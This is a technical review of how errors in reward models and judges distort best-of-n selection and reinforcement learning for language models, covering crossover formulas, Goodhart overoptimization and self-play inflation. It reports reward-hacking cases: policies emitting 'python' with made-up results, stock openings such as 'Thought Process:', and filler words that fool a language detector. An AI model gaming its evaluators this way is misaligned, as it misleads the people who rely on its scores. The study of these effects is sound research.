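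With two draws, the evaluator's choice affects accuracy only when one answer is right and the other wrong. Accuracy therefore improves from n = 1 to n = 2 if the evaluator's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, is more than one half. As n grows, accuracy depends increasingly on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers, which the AUC barely reflects. Combining the change from n = 1 to n = 2 with the outcome at large n gives four patterns.

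| From n = 1 to n = 2 | Highest scores at very large n | Typical accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Correct answers | Steady improvement |
| Falls | Correct answers | Decline, then recovery |
| Rises | Wrong answers | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls | Wrong answers | Steady decline |

The third pattern, which Yano and colleagues call reward hacking, is the most misleading because a developer who tests only small values of n will see accuracy rise.

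Suppose correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m) for large m. A higher mean therefore adds a fixed amount to the top score, while the amount added by a wider spread keeps growing with n. If the spreads are equal, as they are when error is independent of correctness, and correct answers have the higher mean, the top-scoring answer is almost always correct once n is large enough. But if wrong answers vary more, the top-scoring answer is eventually a wrong one, however low their mean. The third pattern arises when correct answers score higher on average and wrong answers vary more.

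Setting the two approximate maxima equal, and ignoring the difference between np and n(1 − p), gives the crossover point:

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

With a gap of 1 between the means and 0.3 between the standard deviations, n* is about 260. Halving the gap between the means to 0.5 reduces n* to about 4. Because the ratio of the gaps is squared and then exponentiated, small errors in measuring the score distributions can change n* greatly.

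The formula is a leading-order approximation of where the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one, and accuracy can peak much earlier. In the first example, where σ_c = 1, σ_w = 1.3 and half of all answers are correct, direct calculation gives an accuracy of 50% for one draw, about 68% for four and a peak of about 71% near 16. Accuracy is still about 64% at n = 260, and falls below the 50% of a random choice only after about 3,000 draws. It peaks early because an answer is most likely to be correct when its score is about 2.4, and the highest score passes that level long before the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one. The formula also omits p, although wrong answers have a larger initial advantage when correct ones are rare. Yano and colleagues propose using the crossover to decide when to stop sampling.

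### Evidence from real reward-model scores

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. The problems came from three mathematics datasets and one dataset of programming contests. Six reward models scored the 10,000 answers for each pairing. The researchers then simulated best-of-n by drawing n of each pairing's answers 1,000 times.

Correct answers had a higher mean score than wrong answers in about 89% of cases. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean but wrong answers' scores varied more, which means accuracy should eventually decline with more draws if scores are normally distributed. Yet accuracy over all problems kept rising up to 8,192 draws. The decline appeared in a separate analysis of the problems where more sampling did harm, shown below for four of the reward models.

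| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Declining problems, n = 32 | Declining problems, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 RB2, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The problems in the last two columns were chosen because they showed a fall, so some fall was inevitable, but its size still matters. On these problems, a developer who increased n from 32 to 8,192 with the smallest Skywork model would lose about three quarters of the correct answers, while the overall average improved.

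The gap between the 71% figure and the rising overall accuracy probably has several causes. For some problems, the crossover may lie beyond 8,192 draws. Variance is also an imperfect guide to the upper tail, because very low scores increase it as much as very high ones, yet an answer with a very low score is never selected. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, wrong answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high scores under all six reward models. The crossover formula also requires normally distributed scores, although the theory of competing tails does not, and normal distributions fitted many problems poorly. In a test on MATH, a set of competition problems, the smallest Skywork model's scores for wrong answers were consistent with a normal distribution on 23% of problems, and with a skewed version of it on 43%.

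### The accuracy ceiling for pass/fail evaluators

Some evaluators only accept or reject, such as a set of tests for a program. A developer can then keep drawing answers until one passes. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, TPR the evaluator's true-positive rate, meaning the share of correct answers it accepts, and FPR its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is

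p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

This value does not depend on the number of draws. Each draw is independent of the answers already rejected, so an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt at a problem is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first.

An evaluator with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05 can still accept mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, here 18. If the policy is right 10% of the time, 67% of accepted answers are correct, but this falls to 15% if the policy is right 1% of the time. Raising that 15% to 90% with the same TPR would require an FPR of about 0.001. False negatives do much less harm because their main effect is that more draws are needed.

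Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact accuracy for a fixed number of draws, n, when one of the accepted answers is chosen at random and accepting none counts as a failure. This accuracy is the ceiling above multiplied by the chance that at least one answer is accepted, so it rises with n and levels off. With p = 0.01, the pool has a 63% chance of containing a correct answer after 100 draws, but the chance of submitting one is only about 15%, and more draws can hardly raise that chance. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for reward models with binary outputs and shows that it falls steadily as the false-positive rate rises.

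When an evaluator gives finer scores, the accuracy of best-of-n has a different limit. Iyengar proves that, as n grows, accuracy approaches the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are correct. This can be higher or lower than the share correct among all answers that would pass a threshold. If wrong answers' scores have the heavier upper tail, the limit is zero, as in Yano and colleagues' theory.

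Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote can lower the pass/fail ceiling. Suppose that on each call the judge accepts each correct answer with probability 0.9. It accepts one in ten of the wrong answers with probability 0.8 and never accepts the rest. When one answer in ten is correct (p = 0.1), the ceiling is 56% with one call. With many calls, the majority vote accepts every correct answer and every wrong answer that had a 0.8 chance of passing, so the ceiling falls to 53%. Iyengar shows that this happens whenever voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real LLM judges met this condition on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, where a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on the GPQA science questions.

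### Why later passes are less trustworthy

The ceiling for any one problem is fixed, but across a set of problems, accepted answers become less reliable as attempts continue. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this in programming. Language models wrote solutions to short tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The benchmarks' original tests served as the evaluator, and much more extensive tests served as the gold evaluator, a trusted check of true quality that plays no part in selection. In one false positive, a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list also converted them to integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

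Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, and this share rose almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy fell. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. The formula explains part of this result, since a lower p lowers the ceiling even if the FPR stays the same. The effect came mostly from tasks with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

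The proportion of false positives grew with the number of attempts because the models solved easy tasks quickly and left the hard ones. A simple model in the paper's appendix illustrates this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It assumes that 58% of tasks are easy, with a 0.87 probability of a correct program on each attempt, and 42% are hard, with a probability of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task but 37% of the time on a hard one. The tests accept the first attempt on 90% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones, so 83% of the tasks left for a second attempt are hard. Programs accepted on the first attempt are correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

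Whether those later attempts are worth making depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If it is no worse than no answer, every additional attempt helps. If the harm from accepting a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the best limit in this model is two attempts, even when computing is free. The best limit is one attempt if the harm is twice the benefit, and three if it is 0.7 times the benefit. In the experiments, the best number was at most five for all four models when the harm was four times the benefit, and zero when the harm was large enough. False positives increased much more steeply for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, than for others, such as Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

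The same mixture of easy and hard problems affects training data. Developers often train a model on answers that pass an evaluator. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that sampling many answers per problem makes it more likely that at least one will pass on problems the model rarely solves, and passing answers to these problems are most often wrong.

Iyengar's later analysis of public data found that difficulty also limits how often a correct answer appears. Llama 3 8B solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. Based on the measured solve rates, they would include one only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, a correct answer appeared 98% of the time, but choosing the most common answer, which requires no separate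 evaluator, was still only about 43% accurate.

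## How training turns evaluator errors into learned behavior

Best-of-n does not change the policy. If a judge overrates answers that begin with a confident phrase, best-of-n returns too many of them, but the policy still produces them at the same rate. Training on the judge's scores raises that rate, so each later round selects from a pool that contains more of the answers the judge overrates. How much the rate rises depends largely on whether the judge makes the same mistakes repeatedly.

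### One update, step by step

Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, adjust the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises its average score. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, for example four or eight.
2. The evaluator scores each answer.
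3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. The algorithm changes the parameters so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages become less likely.
5. The cycle repeats with new prompts and new answers from the changed policy.

Suppose a pass/fail judge accepts one answer out of four. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If the accepted answer is wrong and one of the rejected answers is right, the update pushes the policy toward the wrong answer and away from the right one. If the judge accepts all four or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. As in best-of-n, an error that all the answers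 share has no effect.

Best-of-n uses only the top score, whereas a policy-gradient update uses all the scores. Because the same parameters produce every answer, making one answer more likely also makes similar answers more likely, including answers to other prompts. An evaluator's error on a few answers can therefore become a general tendency in the model.

### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

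Suppose that opening an answer with "Certainly" does not affect its quality. One-off errors will favor this opening in some batches and penalize it in others, so their effects partly cancel. A persistent error, such as a small bonus for the opening, pushes in the same direction every time. If the one-off errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the bonus is 0.05, then over 100 such answers the one-off errors typically add up to about 10, in either direction, and the bonus adds up to 5. Over 10,000 answers, the one-off errors typically add up to about 100 and the bonus to 500.

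A policy mainly learns the part of a reward model's error that similar answers share. If the error on one answer is unrelated to the errors on similar answers, it affects training much as a one-off error would, because the policy rarely writes the same long answer twice. This holds even if the reward model always gives the same answer the same score, and so has no one-off error in the strict sense.

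The normal model shows how much difference repetition makes. Let true quality have a variance of 1, persistent error a variance of 1 and one-off error a variance of 2. If best-of-n scores each answer once, reliability is 1/4, and three quarters of the winner's lead is error. Now consider an idealized form of training in which each round multiplies every possible answer's probability by exp(η × its average score), for a small step size η, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. One-off errors average out of this calculation. In each round,

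rise in average true quality = η × Var(quality)

rise in average error = η × Var(persistent error)

Half of the rise in average score is therefore error. Repetition removes the one-off part of the overstatement but leaves the persistent part, which now recurs in every answer the policy writes.

A similar calculation applies to pass/fail evaluators whose errors are random. On average, a correct answer earns more reward than a wrong one, and the difference equals the evaluator's true-positive rate (TPR) minus its false-positive rate (FPR). With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, the difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect evaluator, so the errors weaken the signal without reversing it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors slow learning but do not change the final outcome, as long as TPR exceeds FPR. When the two are equal, accuracy drifts, and when FPR is higher, accuracy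 falls.

Real training tolerates random errors less uniformly than the theory predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic evaluators used for training or evaluation. In one study, a Qwen model trained with reversed scores on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct scores. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the scores were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning. In other experiments, random errors reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. This is partly because training runs have fixed budgets, so a model that learns more slowly may not catch up before training ends. Many runs also include a KL penalty, which can cause a model trained on a weakened signal to settle at a lower accuracy.

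A model's improvement during training is, on its own, weak evidence that the evaluator's scores were informative. One Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, nearly as much as the 29.1 points it gained with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved. One explanation is that it had already seen the test problems.

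### A controlled comparison

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check, and added errors they chose to the checker. Each of the 500 training steps used 256 answers, four per problem. The table shows the accuracy of single answers to new problems after training.

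| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| One-off: accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| One-off: rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Persistent: rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Persistent: accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
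| Persistent: accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Persistent: accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the evaluator accepted half of all wrong answers at random, Qwen's performance fell by about 3 points. When it accepted every answer that contained "python", Qwen lost its ability to do the task, even though few answers contained the word at first. The policies learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, rather than just adding the word to otherwise normal answers, because the word usually appeared in answers of that kind. "Certainly" did less damage because it could precede a correct calculation. Once nearly every answer contained it, nearly every answer passed, and the evaluator's scores no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

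Persistent rejection of correct answers was much less harmful, because the policies could find correct answers that the checker accepted. In an extreme test, the checker rejected everything written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo added repetitive words that fooled the language detector, and accuracy eventually rose.

To learn which persistent errors a policy picks up, Egashira and colleagues repeated the OLMo experiment with 51 different three-word triggers. The outcome depended mostly on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. "To the result" appeared in 12% of initial answers, usually good ones, and accuracy leveled off at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common but usually appeared in bad answers. The policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering, and accuracy fell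 to 2%. "Let me verify" also usually appeared in bad answers but was less common, at 6%. Training on correct answers made the phrase rarer before the bonus could reinforce it, and accuracy reached 89%.

An error must also recur reliably enough for a policy to learn to exploit it. When the checker accepted wrong "python" answers only half the time, the policies did not learn to exploit the error, and training went almost as well as with no errors. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

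These were planted errors on one arithmetic task, but policies have found similar errors in real evaluators. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which an LLM judge accepted stock openings in place of solutions, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Other persistent errors they describe did no such damage. Incomplete tests for short programs raised training scores by about 8 points without changing accuracy on better tests, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

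### Noisy labels in a fixed dataset

Machine learning has long dealt with noisy labels, but usually in fixed datasets. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of a set of animal photographs at random. Among 100 similar photographs, about 80 will have the right label, so a model that learns the most common label will almost certainly be right, and more photographs make this even more likely. Annotators may also make consistent mistakes, such as always confusing two breeds of dog. More data will not correct these mistakes, but the learner cannot make photographs of those breeds more common, so the share of wrong labels stays the same.

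In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers that the evaluator scores, so the share of wrong scores depends on what the policy has learned. When the arithmetic checker accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, although its rule never changed. Drawing more answers from the policy would have measured more precisely what the checker accepted, but it would not have shown which answers were correct. It would also have given the policy more chances to find answers that the checker overrated.

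A wrong answer key falls between these cases. The policy can learn to give the key's wrong answer, but it can't control which questions have wrong keys. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that replaced correct reference answers with mistakes the policy tended to make. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss grew steadily with the number of wrong references.

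Developers fit a reward model to a fixed set of human comparisons. More comparisons help average out the raters' random slips, but any errors left in the finished model remain while the policy trains against it, so a slip that a rater made only once can become a persistent error.

### Reusing the same test questions

A small test set can also turn chance into persistent error. In the instruction-rewriting loops that Hu and Tang studied, an instruction's score is its accuracy on a sample of questions. With 16 questions, one lucky answer adds 6.25 percentage points. Some instructions happen to suit the sample better than the task. If the loop reuses the same questions, those instructions score too high every round, and later rewrites can build on the same peculiarities. Drawing new questions each round would change which instructions benefit from chance.

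Hu and Tang predicted the overstatement with a version of the normal model. They estimated the spread of true effects from separate pilot runs and the noise from answers to individual questions. The model also accounts for the loop's rule of keeping a rewrite only if it beats the current version, which adds to the selection. With 16 questions, the model predicts an overstatement of 6.0 points for the best rewrite in each round and 9.0 points for those that also pass the rule, close to the measured 9.1.

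| Test questions | Overstatement in first round, measured | Overstatement in first round, predicted | Accumulated inflation, rounds 1–3 | Accumulated inflation, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The close match with 16 questions is partly luck. The prediction was too high on one task, where it gave an overstatement of 5.9 points and the measured value was 1.9, and too low on another, where it gave 7.0 and the measured value was 12.9. Each number is based on only a few kept rewrites. The prediction applies only to the first round because it assumes that the questions were not used in earlier choices.

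The last two columns show how far the current instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 separate questions, after subtracting the starting instruction's own excess. With 16 questions, this inflation nearly doubled between the early and late rounds. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages, the score in loops with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

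Inflation accumulated more slowly than a model of repeated selection on new questions predicts. With 16 questions, later rewrites each added 5.2 points of overstatement, compared with 9.7 in the model. Hu and Tang suggest that a lucky current version is hard to replace because its successors must beat its inflated score. This could also block real improvements. However, when they drew new questions every round in three runs of one setting, the final instructions were no better.

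The same inflation appeared in GEPA, a published program for optimizing instructions. With 16 questions, the reported gain on a question-sorting task was 38.8 points, about twice the real gain of 19.2. On the bank messages, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

### Training on a model's own judgments

In Hu and Tang's loops, the evaluator checked each answer correctly, and the error came from having few questions. In self-play, where a model learns from its own judgments, the checking is unreliable. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and then judge their own answers without seeing the correct ones. The model wrote four answers to each question, and Zhou paired one the model accepted with one it rejected. Zhou then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which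 raised the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one. Like policy-gradient methods, DPO makes answers that the judge prefers more likely.

After two rounds of self-play, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers to the 1,319 test questions, up from 72%. Accuracy, measured by exact match with the reference answers, went from 21% to 20%. In five-round runs tested on 128 questions, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat. The pass rate already exceeded accuracy by about 51 percentage points before training, and self-play widened that gap by 23 points, to 74.

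Because the policy and the judge were the same model, training might simply have made the judge more lenient. Zhou ruled this out as the whole explanation by having the original, untrained judge score the answers. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers produced before training and 89% of those produced after. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. Judges from other model families also accepted them. A panel of three judges still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but a judge that had to give its own answer first rejected almost all of them.

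A control experiment used DPO on the same data but selected answers by exact match instead of by the judge's verdicts. The gap between the judge's pass rate and real accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. When the judge selected the answers, its pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from selecting on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

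Zhou also derives a limit on the gap. If a is the policy's accuracy, then

pass rate − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR) ≤ 1 − a

The pass rate can exceed the accuracy a only if the judge accepts wrong answers. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − a of the total, so the judge has few to accept when the policy is usually right.

| Qwen3 policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play |
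|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8 billion, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4 billion, variant of GSM8K, with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4 billion, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

Zhou produced the large gaps artificially, by disabling the models' step-by-step reasoning and requiring a short, structured reply, which lowered accuracy on problems they can usually solve. These restrictions create many wrong answers without changing the task or the judge, but they make the 74-point gap a poor guide to ordinary use on grade-school problems. A similar risk arises without them when problems are hard enough that the policy is often wrong. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

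Selection without training also widened the gap. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and judged them itself, with its reasoning enabled. For a program picked at random, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the real pass rate on hidden tests. For the program the judge rated highest of the 16, the gap was 59 points, while the real pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. When another model chose among 16 of its own answers on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the gap was 35 points.

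Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model, so the next program that Qwen3-1.7B writes will have the same 20-point excess on average as before. After self-play, a single answer from the policy is more likely to fool the judge, even if nobody uses the judge to select it.

### Why accuracy matters differently in training

Evaluators are usually compared by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they order correctly. An evaluator that orders every pair correctly is ideal for best-of-n, because it always returns the best of the n candidates, however far apart its scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can still be extremely slow.

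The size of a policy-gradient update depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are. If the model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, the updates are tiny, even if it ranks those answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. Other things being equal, variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times longer. They also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but still trains the policy quickly, because it scores one good answer far above all the others.

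Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a high-quality reward model's scores standing in for true quality. Five trained reward models put between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers in the right order. The researchers made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true-quality scores, which kept its ranking perfectly accurate. Training against this sixth model raised true quality much more slowly than training against less accurate ones. Early in training, one of the imperfect models even worked better than the true-quality scores, which also had low variance.

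Across these reward models, the true improvement after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. The sample is small, and it includes a deliberately compressed model that helps make accuracy look unhelpful. In another experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in scores but not the largest rise in true quality, because it was inaccurate. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because policies trained on imperfect scores stop improving sooner and may get worse.

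Recalibrating scores without changing their order cannot change what best-of-n selects, but it can change what a policy learns, because it alters the distances between scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not reliably speed up training. It enlarges the real differences and the sampling noise in the updates by the same factor, and in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues it did not change the pattern of results. The best reward model also differed between policies, since a model may separate one policy's typical answers well but barely separate another's.

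Some evaluator errors can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a policy can shift probability toward mediocre answers with middling scores, which stalls training for a very long time. If the evaluator scores those answers too low, the policy avoids this stall, and true quality rises faster than it would with correct scores. The paper also finds that errors hardly matter on answers that still score low despite the error or that the initial policy almost never writes.

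## How the gap between score and quality grows under pressure

Drawing more candidates or training for longer increases optimization pressure. Researchers plot true quality against a measure of this pressure, usually KL divergence, to predict when quality will stop rising. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found simple formulas for how quality rises and then falls.

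### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

KL divergence compares the probability π(y) of an answer y after optimization with its probability π₀(y) under the original policy. For best-of-n, π(y) is the probability that the procedure returns y.

KL = average of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over the answers produced after optimization

KL divergence, measured here in nats, is 0 when the distribution of answers hasn't changed from the original policy's. Suppose a developer keeps drawing answers from the original policy until one falls in a set that the policy produces one time in ten. Every answer in that set becomes ten times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A more selective filter gives a larger KL divergence. OpenAI uses this kind of filtering to explain why KL divergence measures the amount of optimization.

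Best-of-n resembles a filter that keeps the top 1/n of answers, which would cost ln n nats. The true figure is slightly lower because the winner sometimes falls outside that top group. Let u be the share of the original policy's answers that score below a given answer. All n candidates fall below that point with probability uⁿ, so best-of-n makes an answer at that point n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n among winners,

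KL of best-of-n = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Candidates | KL (nats) | √KL | Normal maximum mₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.27 |

This formula does not include the evaluator, so an evaluator that ranked answers by an irrelevant property would produce the same KL divergence as a perfect one. The divergence therefore measures the strength of the selection, not whether it improved the answers.

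Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is exact when answers never repeat and scores never tie. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short ones may not. If a policy has only two possible answers, equally likely, selection can at most double the probability of the better one. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 for 1,000 candidates. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found a clear discrepancy at about 20 candidates.

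Researchers often plot results against the square root of KL divergence because gains in score tend to be proportional to it. If scores under the original policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, raising their average by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) nats. The largest possible gain is therefore σ√(2 × KL), and doubling it requires four times the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that a similar square-root limit holds whenever the original policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. With normal scores, best-of-n achieves 91% of the largest possible gain with four candidates and about 95% with 60,000.

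### A model in place of human raters

Measuring true quality at many levels of pressure would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Each smaller model then served as the evaluator, while the gold evaluator measured the results.

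The policy was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. The researchers optimized it using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. They shifted all scores so that the original policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter evaluator. Among 10 answers, the evaluator scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was about potholes, with a score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The riddle also shows a limit of the method, since the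 pothole answer received a higher gold score than the correct answer, "A sponge".

### Where quality peaks

On average, the gold score rose and then fell while the evaluator's score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gain in gold score over the original policy:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × ln d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the evaluator and differ between the two formulas. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats, well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. They checked the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the early part of each curve and extrapolating. That formula can't be right at the very start of training, where it implies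 an infinitely steep rise.

The best-of-n gain peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score.) The gain returns to zero at twice the peak distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 candidates. The gain is 0.90 with 16 candidates, 0.95 with 1,000, and 0.66 with 60,000. The chosen answer would become as bad as an unselected one only at about 24 million candidates. The curve is so flat near its peak that a developer who drew several times too many candidates would waste computing power but lose little quality.

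For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b × ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance. The peak's location is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 nats.

### Separating noise from the downturn

Gao and colleagues interpret the formulas using two of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, regressional Goodhart (selection for noise) and extremal Goodhart (the relationship between score and quality breaks down at extreme scores). The evaluator's score rises roughly in proportion to d. If noise were the only problem, the gold score would also rise in proportion to d, but less steeply. They therefore attribute the difference between the two slopes to noise, and most of the b term, which causes the downturn, to extremal effects.

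Under the normal model, noise should make both score and true quality rise almost linearly with d. The winner's leads in score and in quality are both proportional to mₙ, which is itself nearly proportional to d. For large n, mₙ is roughly √(2 ln n) and d is roughly √(ln n). In the table above, mₙ is always between 1.29 and 1.35 times d. Quality therefore never turns down as d increases.

With a downturn, the gap between score and quality grows faster than d. Suppose the score rises by 1.5 for each unit of d, with a = 1 and b = 0.25 as before. The gap is then

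gap = (1.5 − 1) × d + 0.25 × d²

As d rises from 1 (about six candidates) to 3 (about 22,000), the noise's contribution to the gap grows from 0.50 to 1.50 and the downturn's grows from 0.25 to 2.25. A test with few candidates would mostly reveal the noise and give little warning of the downturn, which contributes more when there are many candidates.

This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly, for instance by adding known amounts of noise. The downturn does rule out the normal model as a complete explanation. Dividing the gap into exact shares is harder because the evaluator's scores were not quite linear in d. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for these scores, and their fits underestimated them at high KL divergence.

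### Evaluator size, training data and policy size

Larger evaluators did better with both methods. For best-of-n, a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted every evaluator, and only b changed, falling as size increased. A larger evaluator therefore delayed the downturn and raised the peak, and the trend was regular enough to predict the peak gold score from the evaluator's size.

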